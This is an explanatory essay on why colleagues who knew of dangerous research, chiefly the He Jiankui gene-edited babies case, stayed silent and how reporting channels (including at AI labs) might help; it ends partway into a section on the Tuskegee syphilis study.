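# Why informed peers stay silent about dangerous research, and how AI labs could surface early warnings

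## Who hears of dangerous research, and what they can do about it

Researchers discuss plans with former supervisors, ask friends in other laboratories about methods, recruit advisers for their companies and send early results to people whose opinion they value. When a project is dangerous or unethical, these colleagues are often the first people outside it who could raise the alarm. An informed peer is a researcher or adviser who knows or strongly suspects what a project is doing but does not run it. A dangerous project may harm the people in an experiment, as in the best-known biomedical cases, or people who have never heard of the work, which is the main worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

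Many informed peers say nothing in public. Some sixty people outside the study knew or suspected what the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui was doing before the world learned, in November 2018, of the first babies born from gene-edited embryos. Cohen (2019) reported that count, compiled by He's own publicist, in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*. AI labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models, also do much of their work out of public view, so an early warning about an AI project is likely to start with someone who has private knowledge of it. The biomedical cases are older, so journalists and inquiries have had time to work out who knew and what they did.

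### Who knows, and how much

Team members handle the samples, write the code or look after the patients, so they can describe the work first-hand. But the person they would have to report often controls their pay, their authorship and their next job. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who works on gene editing, described the meeting at which He Jiankui announced that he would start editing human embryos for pregnancy. A graduate student from the laboratory sat through the meeting and, as far as Porteus could recall, said nothing.

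A project leader may have advisers and confidants outside the team, such as a former supervisor, a member of a company's scientific board, an ethicist or an investor. They are often senior, and the leader has less power over their careers than over those of team members. But most of what they know is what the leader chose to tell them, usually expecting them to keep it to themselves.

People in the field who are further from the research may hear rumours about it at a conference or from a friend of a friend. They haven't promised anyone secrecy, but they can prove almost nothing. There are probably many such people in AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes the industry as relatively tight-knit and cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's frequent mentions of San Francisco gossip.

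Informed peers can differ greatly in how much they know, and this matters as much as their position. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, Greely (2019) named seven academics who had talked with He Jiankui about editing human embryos. All seven said they had discouraged it. Several said they had suspected he might be doing it anyway, and a few had known of the pregnancies for months.

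Someone who hears of a plan has the best chance of preventing harm, but also the most reason to doubt that harm will occur, since plans change and many come to nothing. Porteus berated He Jiankui and, as he later told Cohen, assumed the rebuke had dissuaded him. But the trial was already well under way, and the team had made one unsuccessful attempt to transfer an edited embryo. So someone who thinks they are hearing about a plan can have much less time to act than they believe.

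Results remove most of the doubt, but by then some of the harm may have happened. Speaking up can still be worthwhile. *Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the gene-editing case, argues that disclosure even after the first two babies were born could have prevented the pregnancy that led to a third.

Suspicion is the hardest kind of knowledge to act on, because it is unclear how strong it has to be. Greely lists possible thresholds for a duty to report: certainty, "clear and convincing" evidence, a preponderance of the evidence (the wrongdoing is more likely than not), or reasonable suspicion. Requiring certainty means that most projects are reported too late, while a low threshold lets in grudges and gossip. Legal protection for people who report wrongdoing often depends on reasonable belief. Government Accountability Project's *What is a Whistleblower?* gives a common legal definition,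 which requires the reporter to reasonably believe that the information is evidence of wrongdoing. A person with good grounds can meet this test even if the concern later proves mistaken.

### Possible responses

An informed peer's options differ mainly in how far they spread the information. The most limited is private dissuasion, in which the peer argues with the person running the project and tells no one else. This is easy to do and keeps the conversation open, and it must sometimes work, though successes leave few traces. But the peer usually has no way to check whether it worked. Porteus, for example, heard nothing more from He Jiankui after their meeting.

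A colleague can also refuse to take part by declining to advise, taking their name off a paper or leaving the company. This may slow the project if it needs their skill or reputation. But the project also loses a critic, and nobody new learns of the danger unless the colleague tells someone else why they refused.

An internal report goes to someone inside the organisation, such as a manager, an ethics committee, a hotline or the board. Outsiders can make one too. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told Gizmodo that a scientist who hears of unethical work should, at minimum, find the researcher's dean or supervisor and ask whether they know of it and approve. Greely thinks this is much harder than it sounds when the two scientists work at different institutions, and asks how a Stanford professor would have contacted someone at He Jiankui's university in Shenzhen. Even with the dean's address, the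 outsider needs some assurance that the dean is independent of the project, will look into the matter and will not simply forward the letter to the researcher. A reporting channel, which has a named recipient and a set procedure for handling reports, is supposed to provide that assurance.

An external report goes to someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator or a legislator. Publicity is the widest form of external report, and nobody can take it back. Porteus told Xconomy that he could have called reporters and let them investigate, gone public himself, or alerted people in China. He was not sure any of these would have been right, because he thought science would lose a great deal if colleagues could no longer trust one another to keep a confidence.

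Porteus wished that he had described the situation to someone more senior without breaking confidence, and that he had called others whom He Jiankui might have told. Such consultation is a step between talking privately to the researcher and reporting him. It would have taken little effort, and it might have shown several people who had each tried alone to dissuade He Jiankui that dissuasion was not working.

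People who report concerns tend to move from internal to external channels, but the sources disagree about how often they start internally. *Making sense of it all* reports, based on the research literature, that in almost all cases people raise concerns internally more than once before they turn to anyone outside. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known cases and found that half of the first reports and at least 83% of the last ones were external. They drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which are unlikely to include someone who settles a problem quietly with a manager. The share of people who first report externally is therefore probably lower than half in general.

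Social psychology describes two ways a group of informed people can fail to act even though many of them are worried. In the bystander effect, people are less likely to act, or act more slowly, when others who could act are present. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports experiments that found this effect. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately worry but take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. This is a special case of the misjudgement of peers' attitudes, which *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) reviews. The two problems call for different remedies. People who expect someone else to report need to know that nobody has, while people misled by their peers' calm need to hear that their peers are worried too.

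### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the standard definition of whistleblowing, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them.

Under this definition, a whistleblower is a current or former member of the organisation who lacks the authority to stop the practice directly, so a director who orders a project to end is not a whistleblower. The complaint must concern conduct that the whistleblower believes the organisation has no right to engage in, so a proposal for running it better does not qualify. The whistleblower also has to tell someone. Near and Miceli use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" and "exit" and classify whistleblowing as voice, so a researcher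 who resigns in disgust and never explains why has not blown the whistle.

Near and Miceli counted both internal complaints and public disclosures as whistleblowing, though some earlier writers reserved the word for people who went public. Near and Miceli reasoned that a report to anyone may be threatening enough, since it shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. Their definition also covers legal conduct that the observer thinks is immoral or illegitimate. This matters for AI, where a lab could take a reckless risk without breaking any rule. For the same reason, it helps to use the word for reporting danger, as well as wrongdoing, to someone who can act on it.

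The definition does not cover Porteus, however, because he worked at Stanford and had no position in He Jiankui's university, companies or trial. *Making sense of it all* points out that the whole circle of confidants was outside the organisation, mostly in other countries, so a disclosure by one of them would not strictly have been a standard case of whistleblowing.

In 2014, Miceli, Dreyfus and Near used the term "bellringers" for outsiders who disclose an organisation's wrongdoing to someone who can stop it or spread the news. Van Erp and Loyens (2018) take up the term in *Why External Witnesses Report Organizational Misconduct to Inspectorates*. One example is Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competitor of the fraudulent investment manager Bernard Madoff and sent the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a long report of his suspicions. The university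 researchers who detected Volkswagen's diesel fraud are another.

Outsiders can play a significant part in exposing wrongdoing. van Erp and Loyens cite a study of major American corporate frauds between 1994 and 2006 in which clients and competitors accounted for 6.3% of detections, close to the SEC's 7%. Yet they describe systematic research on what moves outsiders to report as very limited. Beri and Baker could be sure of only two outsiders among their 30 cases. Most of what researchers have measured about whistleblowing therefore concerns employees. An employer cannot dismiss an outside peer, so the usual punishments for raising a concern are less of a threat. The peer can still lose collaborators or be sued for defamation, and may find that a hotline or a protective law was written for staff. Some arrangements are broader, such as the SEC's reward programme, which lets people submit information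 about a company without being its employees.

### Working out who knew

Investigators and journalists reconstruct who knew what from emails, official inquiries and interviews. Emails are the best guide to dates, because nobody wrote them with the later scandal in mind, but they are incomplete and open to more than one reading. Greely wrote that none of the seven academics had told anyone in advance what he knew. One of them was Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford. But BioSpace's *CRISPR Scandal Drags in Another US Researcher, Stanford’s Quake* reports that emails later quoted in The New York Times seem to show that Quake had taken his concerns to a leading expert on gene editing and had urged He Jiankui to go through ethics committees. In another email, which Cohen confirmed, Quake called the pregnancy "quite an achievement". Quake says he discouraged the experiment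 and does not approve of it.

Inquiries can compel answers that a journalist cannot, but they may publish very little. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and the ethicist William Hurlbut and cleared all three without releasing details. Cohen reports that the Chinese provincial investigation of He Jiankui published no documentation and did not name the investigators.

Interviews fill the gaps, but witnesses have reason to understate what they knew. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, first told Cohen's magazine, Science, that he knew He Jiankui only as an acquaintance from academic meetings. When the magazine presented details of their contacts, Zhang conceded that the two had discussed opening a clinic together, but insisted that he had nothing to do with the gene-edited babies. The genome scientist Yu Jun acknowledged attending a meeting where couples considered consent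 forms for the experiment, but said that he was chatting about something else and did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos. Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, was at the same meeting. Deem's lawyers later said that he had not met the parents of the reported children or anyone else whose embryos were edited. This could be true even though he attended, if the couples in the room were not among those whose embryos the team later edited.

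People can also have an interest in overstating how many others knew. Ryan Ferrell, the publicist who counted the sixty, had worked for He Jiankui and by 2019 was working part-time for He Jiankui's wife. The more people who knew, the less He Jiankui looks like a lone rogue. Cohen confirmed many of the contacts with the people concerned, so the count is still worth keeping, but Ferrell's ties are a reason to treat "knew or suspected" as a wide category.

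Hindsight can also mislead, because once the outcome is public, every earlier hint seems to point towards it and people overlook the reassuring signs. He Jiankui told Porteus that an ethics committee had approved the work. In early 2017 he had also written that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". A listener at the time had to weigh such statements against the alarming ones without knowing which would turn out to be true. The known cases also cannot show how often a worrying hint is a false alarm, because people forget rumours about experiments that never took place, and wrongdoing that nobody reported may never come to light.

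The best protection against both dangers is to fix the dates first and judge people only by what they had heard by then. Four questions do most of the work in each case:

1. Who knew what, and when? A rumour in one year and a set of results in the next give the same person different responsibilities.
2. What did they do? Private objections count here, even when they failed and nobody else heard them.
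3. What held them back? People's own explanations are evidence, though they gave many of them after the scandal broke.
4. What finally made it public? It may have been an informed peer, a journalist, or the project leader's own announcement.

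## The gene-edited babies of 2018 and the sixty people who knew or suspected

He Jiankui wanted to produce children who could resist HIV. The virus enters immune cells with the help of a surface protein made from a gene called CCR5. Some people inherit a version of the gene with 32 DNA letters missing, which makes them hard for the virus to infect. He Jiankui's team at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen tried to disable CCR5 in embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The team recruited eight couples in which the husband had HIV and the wife did not.

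The edit had little medical purpose. Drugs kept the fathers' virus under control, and the team washed it out of the sperm before fertilisation, so the children were not going to catch it from them. At best, the edit could protect them from infection later in life, but it did not do so reliably. He Jiankui acknowledged that one of the twin girls had only one edited copy of the gene and so had no protection. According to *Making sense of it all*, neither girl had the natural 32-letter deletion, and the procedure also changed their DNA in unintended places.

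Many scientists opposed germline editing for any disease at that stage. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants can inherit, so a mistake could pass to people who never agreed to the experiment. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Early in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine was a little more permissive, concluding that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria.

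### From the first confidence to exposure

In August 2016, more than two years before the public heard of the plan, He Jiankui visited Stanford and told Stephen Quake that he wanted to be the first to create gene-edited babies. The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies* describes the emails that followed, which Quake showed to the newspaper. In one, He Jiankui promised to get local ethics approval "before we move on to the first genetic edited human baby" and asked Quake to keep this confidential.

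In January 2017 he spoke at a small private meeting in Berkeley, California, on the ethics of gene editing. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, and the Stanford ethicist William Hurlbut had organised it. The talk covered work on CCR5 in mice, monkeys and human embryos that could not develop. Doudna told Cohen that she had no idea he planned to use the technique in patients. The talk made little impression on her because other Chinese groups had already published similar embryo work.

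About five weeks later, on 7 March, He Jiankui applied to HarMoniCare, a Shenzhen hospital, for ethics approval. The application carried the signatures of seven members of the hospital's ethics committee. Its chair had once been a director of Direct Genomics, a DNA-sequencing company that He Jiankui had founded. After the scandal broke, the hospital said the committee had not met to review the application and it suspected forgery. Provincial investigators found that he had forged the ethics papers, and The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020) reports that he pleaded guilty to the forgery.

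The first two couples went through the consent forms on 10 June 2017, with Michael Deem and Yu Jun present. Five days earlier, He Jiankui had met Hurlbut at Stanford without telling him that the study was under way. In July, He Jiankui spoke at a CRISPR conference and closed with a slide about Jesse Gelsinger, whose death in a gene therapy trial had set that field back. He Jiankui urged his audience to go slowly, because "a single case of failure may kill the entire field", and again did not mention his own trial.

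Early in 2018, after one embryo transfer had failed, He Jiankui returned to Stanford for the meeting at which Matthew Porteus berated him. Cohen dates the meeting to January, but Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) dates it to February.

The transfer that led to the twins took place in late March. In April, He Jiankui sent emails headed "Success!" to Quake and to Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts who advised Direct Genomics. *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) describes Mello's correspondence, which the Associated Press (AP) obtained through a public records request. He Jiankui told Quake that the transfer had taken place ten days earlier, but told Mello twelve, according to the copy Gizmodo quotes.

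The girls were born prematurely in October. He Jiankui and his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, had planned to announce the births a month or two after a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong, with a journal paper and an exclusive for an AP reporter. But on 8 November a description of the trial, which He Jiankui had posted without Ferrell's knowledge, appeared in an official Chinese registry. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found it and published the story on 26 November, the day before the summit was due to start. The AP then released its account of the births.

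The experiment was revealed by its leader's own paperwork and a journalist's search. None of the sixty people on Ferrell's list had gone public. On 29 November the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work. Thirteen months later a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two collaborators lighter sentences.

### What the main confidants knew and did

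The table lists the informed peers whose cases are best documented. Most of it comes from Cohen. The other sources are The New York Times for Quake, Choi and Marchione for Mello, and the Associated Press for DeWitt and for parts of the entries on Deem, Hurlbut and Porteus. The second column shows whether each person knew of the plan before the embryo transfer in late March 2018 or learned of it after a pregnancy had begun.

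| Informed peer | Knew before the transfer? | What they knew, and when | Response | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford bioengineer and former supervisor | Yes | The plan in August 2016, the pregnancy in April 2018, the births in October | Called it a terrible idea, then urged ethics approval and proper consent; told two experts; advised on publication | Trusted the hospital's approval and thought oversight was the hospital's job |
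| Michael Deem, Rice University bioengineer and doctoral adviser | Yes | Attended the consent meeting in June 2017 | Told the AP that he had encouraged the work and played a large part in it | Defended the work on the strength of earlier animal experiments; his lawyers later denied that he took part in human research |
| Yu Jun, genome scientist, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Disputed | Attended the same meeting; says he did not know of a plan to implant edited embryos | None known | It was not his business |
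| Bill Efcavitch, biotech executive and Direct Genomics adviser | Yes | An early confidant; learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Asked why He Jiankui would take such a risk with his career | Doubted that any pregnancy would be viable |
| Steve Lombardi, consultant and former biotech chief executive | Yes | The ambition in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics; approached possible investors | Thought the technique too crude for now but germline editing inevitable |
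| William Hurlbut, Stanford ethicist | Yes | The wish to edit embryos, from 2017; suspected an implantation in autumn 2018 | Argued with him for many hours | Hoped that a close relationship would slow him down |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford physician | Yes | The plan and the claimed approval, early in 2018 | Rebuked him for at least half an hour; told him to consult senior Chinese colleagues | Assumed that he had dissuaded him |
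| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and Direct Genomics adviser | Partly | A general conversation in November 2017; the pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected by email; stayed on the company's board until December | Says he had no idea that He Jiankui meant to do it himself |
| Ryan Ferrell, publicist | No | Learned after the pregnancy had begun | Took charge of publicity and moved to Shenzhen | Thought it would be a huge story whatever he did |
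| Pei Duanqing, stem cell scientist and co-organiser of the Hong Kong summit | No, by two unnamed sources' account | The implanted embryos, a few months before the summit | Strongly criticised the work, by the same account | Declined to discuss it, citing an investigation |
| Mark DeWitt, Berkeley biophysicist | Unclear | Saw a draft paper about the twins | Says he tried to dissuade him; gave general comments but denies editing the paper | None known |

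Quake, Deem, Efcavitch, Lombardi, Hurlbut and Porteus all knew of the ambition before the transfer, so a report from any of them might have prevented the twins' birth. Quake had about nineteen months to make one, and Porteus had at most three.

Mello's case is less clear. In November 2017 He Jiankui approached him during a break at a company meeting and talked about using CRISPR to stop parents passing HIV to their children. Mello put him in touch with a colleague, infectious disease specialist Katherine Luzuriaga, for advice on a therapy that He Jiankui was "contemplating". Mello's university says that the conversation was hypothetical, and that Luzuriaga had one brief phone call with He Jiankui and did not know the advice could serve work on embryos. Mello may well not have realized that He Jiankui meant editing embryos, since that was an odd way to prevent HIV transmission when doctors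 could already prevent it.

A report made after the pregnancy began could not have undone the edit, but it might have brought the mother independent medical care, and it could have prevented the third child. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Here's what we know about the mystery surrounding China’s gene-edited babies* (2019), that child was due in late summer 2019, so the embryo transfer probably took place in autumn 2018. Quake, Efcavitch and Mello had known since April that the team was willing to implant edited embryos.

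### Why they did not report it

Several confidants thought the experiment would never happen or would not work. Porteus rebuked He Jiankui and took the silence that followed as a sign that he had succeeded. Porteus also knew that Hurlbut was talking to He Jiankui and assumed that Hurlbut was discouraging him too. Quake said of the 2016 conversation that he had not thought the experiment was something his former student "would seriously do". Efcavitch told Cohen that once he knew of the pregnancy, he secretly hoped it would fail.

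In June 2017, Quake received a document saying that a hospital committee had given the proposal ethics approval. This reassured him, and he concluded that the hospital was now responsible. Quake had expected a committee either to supervise the work properly or to refuse it, and had assumed that He Jiankui would stop if it refused. The same claim of approval angered Porteus, who objected that the edit met no medical need and that He Jiankui had not discussed the plan in public. Anyone could have raised these objections without knowing whether the approval was genuine.

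Quake told The New York Times that any hint of misconduct would have made him "very aggressive about telling people". Quake arguably had such a hint in October 2018, when He Jiankui told him that two hospitals had been involved and only one had given approval. Quake told him to straighten it out. He Jiankui later wrote that the second hospital had now signed to acknowledge the first one's letters, and Quake replied, "Great news, thanks for the update." The babies had already been born by then, so it was too late for the second hospital to meaningfully review the experiment.

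Confidentiality discouraged people from reporting the work more than from discussing it. He Jiankui repeatedly asked for secrecy, and scientists normally expect colleagues to respect such requests. Even so, Quake forwarded the pregnancy email to a senior gene-editing expert and in late October texted another prominent scientist about the birth, adding that the news should stay quiet for a few more weeks. *Making sense of it all* argues that scientists have no general legal right to confidentiality in their correspondence, and that their moral right to it no longer holds when the research is serious enough. It bases the duty to report on professional codes of conduct. A general duty to rescue people when one can do so with little sacrifice would not be enough to establish that duty, since a scientist who informs on a colleague may lose collaborators.

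Many of the confidants also had business ties to He Jiankui. Deem, Efcavitch, Yu and Mello advised Direct Genomics, and Deem told the AP that he held "a small stake" in He Jiankui's two companies. Quake invented the sequencing technique that Direct Genomics licensed. A company release named him as an adviser, but he says he declined the position. Lombardi was looking for investors and, in 2017, approached some about a new venture in what He Jiankui called "genetic medical tourism".

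Nobody has shown that anyone stayed silent because of these ties. Mello says he took no payment, and Ferrell says He Jiankui kept embryo editing apart from Direct Genomics because it might harm the business. But so many people came to know because the company gave He Jiankui regular contact with senior foreign scientists who already had a reason to stay on good terms with him.

Some people thought the experiment was not their business. Yu was the bluntest, telling Cohen that he pays very little attention to things that don't concern him. Mello worried about the risk to the child and wrote that he did not want anyone to think he approved, but he also asked He Jiankui to stop keeping him informed. This protected Mello from seeming to endorse the work but did nothing to protect the child. Mello remained on the company's scientific board for eight more months.

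Hurlbut had a more active reason for keeping the conversation private. He told Cohen that he was building a relationship with He Jiankui that might "preempt foolish behavior", and he could hardly have continued it after reporting him. But after what Hurlbut describes as a single deep conversation, He Jiankui listed him on an acknowledgements slide at the 2017 conference, which Hurlbut suspects was done to gain credibility.

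It was also hard to know whom to tell. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin who helped lead the Hong Kong summit, told Choi and Marchione that it was unclear how anyone would have raised concerns about the project. Quake made the same point when he described how an expert responded to the pregnancy email he had forwarded. The expert answered that he had assumed this had already happened, and Quake noticed that the expert did not tell him to notify "the mythical science police". The scientist Quake texted in October was no more alarmed and suggested that He Jiankui present the work in Hong Kong.

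These exchanges look like pluralistic ignorance, since Quake took two experts' calm as a sign that he didn't need to do anything more. His own messages were also calm. He told the first expert that the pregnancy was probably the first human germline editing and would be "big news", and that he had urged ethics approval. The recipient could easily have concluded that Quake was dealing with the matter. But both experts may simply have thought germline editing was inevitable, and not have been hiding any worry.

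### What Stanford and Rice concluded

Stanford reviewed the roles of Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut after SUSTech's president accused Quake of giving instructions for the experiment, the papers and the publicity. A faculty member and an outside investigator conducted the review, which cleared all three. *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* (2019) reports that the three did not participate in the embryo research and had no research, financial or organisational ties to it. The reviewers found that Stanford researchers had expressed serious concerns. When He Jiankui went ahead anyway, the researchers urged him to obtain informed consent and ethics approval, and he told them he had the approvals.

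In a letter to Quake, which The New York Times obtained, the university wrote that he had "observed proper scientific protocol". The emails support much of this, although they contain no instruction to stop. Quake says he gave that advice in person in 2016, before most of the correspondence. The published findings answer SUSTech's accusation that he helped to run the project, but they do not settle whether any of the three should have told someone in authority.

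How much Hurlbut knew is still somewhat unclear. He told the AP in late 2018 that at his most recent meeting with He Jiankui, four or five weeks earlier, he had suspected an attempt to implant an edited embryo. The Stanford Daily quotes him as saying he had "no clue" that He Jiankui had already implanted embryos. Both statements could be true if the second refers to their earlier meetings, or if Hurlbut distinguished suspecting from knowing.

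Rice University began investigating Deem as soon as the story broke. CNN's *Rice professor under investigation for role in 'world's first gene-edited babies'* (2018) quotes the university as saying it had "no knowledge of this work". Rice has not published its conclusions, and Deem left in the summer of 2020.

Evidence suggests that Deem took an active part in the project. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In 'CRISPR Babies' Project* (2019) reports that the team submitted a paper about the work to *Nature* with Deem as senior author. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a later STAT report in which a source with knowledge of the project said that Deem regularly received data on the research subjects, including DNA sequences from the edited children.

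Deem denies this through his lawyers. In BioSpace's *The Other Shoe Dropped*, they say that he does not do human research and did none on this project. They also deny that he met the edited children's parents, but *Who is He Jiankui’s mentor Michael Deem* (2018) cites an early quotation in which he says, "I met the parents", and that he was there for their informed consent. He might have been speaking loosely about couples who later dropped out. If STAT's source is right, he participated in the project, and "informed peer" understates his role.

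### Would a report have stopped him?

*Making sense of it all* argues that speaking up would almost certainly have stopped the experiment, because it closed at once when the news came out. That is good evidence that publicity would have worked, but weaker evidence that a private report would have. By the time the Chinese government ordered a halt, the story was on front pages around the world and more than a hundred Chinese scientists had signed a declaration calling the research "crazy". The online edition of the People's Daily, an official newspaper, had at first celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article as the condemnation spread. An official who received a private letter in 2017 might also have welcomed the work, and might never have changed his or her mind without a public outcry.

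The easiest first step was probably to ask the hospital about the supposed approval, which Quake received in June 2017, nine months before the transfer. Nobody is known to have done so. The hospital and the investigators say the signatures were forged, and He Jiankui's guilty plea makes forgery more likely. In that case, a short message asking the hospital to confirm the signatures could have exposed the fraud. If they were genuine, the message would have reached a committee whose chair had been a director of He Jiankui's company.

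A complaint could also have gone to SUSTech, which had the power to suspend him. The university later said it had been unaware of the project. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not one of the sixty, doubts that the Chinese authorities were unaware, because the country has extensive surveillance and He Jiankui was not especially secretive. Church is inferring this, and Chinese health officials deny it. But Cohen obtained a text message in which He Jiankui said he had discussed the announcement date with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He Jiankui identified this person as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not respond to questions. If some local officials knew and approved, a complaint to them would have achieved little.

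A complaint to national health officials would have raised the question of which rule the project broke. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo in a womb, but they were not legally binding, and China had no explicit law on the subject at the time. The court eventually convicted He Jiankui and his two collaborators of practising medicine illegally, partly because they lacked the necessary qualifications. Investigators also found that the team had substituted other people's blood for the husbands' in tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. The foreign confidants probably didn't know about the missing qualifications or the substituted blood, but they could have reported the breach of the guidelines, and officials who wanted to act could have found the rest.

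Some confidants had much stronger evidence than others. Porteus had only a conversation. Quake had a written statement of intent from 2016 and the approval document, and from April 2018 both he and Mello had emails announcing a pregnancy. Doudna received an email about the births, with a manuscript attached, a few days before the story broke, and at first she thought even this was a joke.

A report could also have led He Jiankui to move the project abroad. Lombardi recalled that He was considering Thailand for his new company because regulators there might be friendlier. But moving would have taken time and money, and the couples and embryologists he was working with were in China.

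All this suggests that a documented report by several well-known scientists, sent to the hospital and to national officials, would probably have delayed the experiment and might well have ended it. A single letter from Porteus to SUSTech would have been much less certain to work, but it would not have had to work alone. An inquiry from Stanford might have worried the hospital or frightened a member of the team, and Porteus could still have gone to a journalist if nothing happened.

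Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, told the AP that speaking up was an ethical responsibility, though not a legal one. Charo was more sympathetic, telling The New York Times that scientists are not necessarily complicit if they advise a colleague to follow ethical standards in the hope that institutions will step in. That defence depends on the institutions being real and independent, and the confidants relied on He Jiankui's word that they were.

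### Did scientific leaders help to cause the case?

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University and William Hurlbut's son, thinks the focus on silent individuals lets scientific leaders off too lightly. The younger Hurlbut told Cohen that the 2017 National Academies report helped give rise to He Jiankui. In his view, a small group led by scientists took it upon itself to decide how society should govern the technology and failed to draw a bright enough red line. The story of one rogue among responsible scientists is convenient for those leaders, he says.

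GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis* reports that He Jiankui's ethics application cited a National Academies report as justification for editing CCR5. At a dinner in Hong Kong, Charo, who had helped lead the academies' 2017 committee, asked him whether he understood the principles in such reports. He said he had met all the criteria, an answer that she said "rocked me back". The committee had called its own criteria "necessarily vague". Vague criteria may make it easier for an ambitious researcher to believe he meets them and harder for a colleague to report a clear breach.

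The committee's members reject the charge. Richard Hynes, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said it was "straining the facts" to claim that the report gave any licence to the experiment, since He Jiankui had ignored its strict conditions. Hynes accepts that self-regulation failed in this case but thinks it remains a useful addition to government regulation. Charo asked whether anyone could really believe that a call for a moratorium would have changed He Jiankui's mind.

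The dates support Hynes and Charo on the origin of the plan. He Jiankui told Quake of his ambition in August 2016, and the Guangdong investigation found that he had started assembling his team that June, months before the report came out. The report therefore did not give him the idea, though it may have given him better arguments. Benjamin Hurlbut's argument about the culture around the work is stronger. Porteus and Pei both helped to write the 2017 report. He Jiankui told Porteus of his plans and, according to Cohen's two sources, told Pei about the implanted embryos. Both men condemned what they heard, but the report gave them no procedure for passing it on. Benjamin Hurlbut is not neutral either, since GEN names him and his father among the people He Jiankui confided in.

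### Proposals for a place to report

Two international bodies later tried to fill this gap. One of them, a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society, published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in 2020. The report left each country to decide whether to permit germline editing. But its eleventh recommendation, which the International Science Council reproduces, called for an international mechanism that would receive concerns about research that departs from accepted standards, pass them to the relevant national authorities and disclose them publicly.

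The World Health Organization (WHO) made a similar commitment the following year. UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reports that the WHO would bring people together to develop an accessible, confidential way to report gene-editing research that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe.

Charo had asked where a worried scientist could go, and either mechanism would have provided a place. The commission's provision for public disclosure matters a great deal because passing a report to the Chinese authorities would have carried the risks already described. Public disclosure would have made a report harder to bury, and a single recipient might have noticed that several scientists were describing the same project. The WHO's promise of confidentiality addresses the fear of losing colleagues' trust, but it offers limited protection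 when the researcher has told only a few people and can guess who reported him.

There is no sign that either mechanism was operating in 2026. WHO's page *Human genome editing* still lists the reporting of illegal and unethical research among the challenges. The scandal did not end the demand for embryo editing either. Within a year, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov had announced a plan to edit embryos, and Doudna had said she knew of others who wanted to do so.

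Some of that ambition is now public. In 2025 the American startups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced they were pursuing embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive said it had raised about $30 million and would study safety first. This is an improvement on 2016, because critics can question a company's plans before it has a patient. But outsiders can't learn from an announcement of research when or in which country a company intends to transfer an embryo. The United States does not allow edited embryos to be used for pregnancy, so a company in a hurry would have reason to look abroad. An adviser who learned of such a move would know more clearly than Porteus did that the threat was serious, but would still have no international body to report it to.

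## The Tuskegee syphilis study, published in journals for decades

He Jiankui's confidants often explained their silence by saying he had spoken to them in confidence. Nobody asked for secrecy about the Tuskegee syphilis study, which the US Public Health Service (PHS) ran in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. The researchers published their results in medical journals, where any doctor could read that they were following hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis.

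### What the researchers did

Syphilis is a sexually transmitted infection that can lie dormant for years and then damage the heart, the nervous system and the eyes. The US Public Health Service (PHS) wanted to record what the disease did to untreated people. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), a PHS agency, took over the study after the Second World War. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 600 men at the start, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. The historian Susan Reverby (2022), in *An Opportunity of This Kind*, counts about 624 men over the study's forty years, 427 of them with the disease.

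Many of the men were sharecroppers. The researchers told them they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free meals, tonics and aspirin. They also performed painful spinal taps to see whether the infection had reached the nervous system. The PHS wanted to autopsy every man who died. Alabama law required signed permission for this, so the PHS offered to help with burial costs. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York health foundation, supplied the money.

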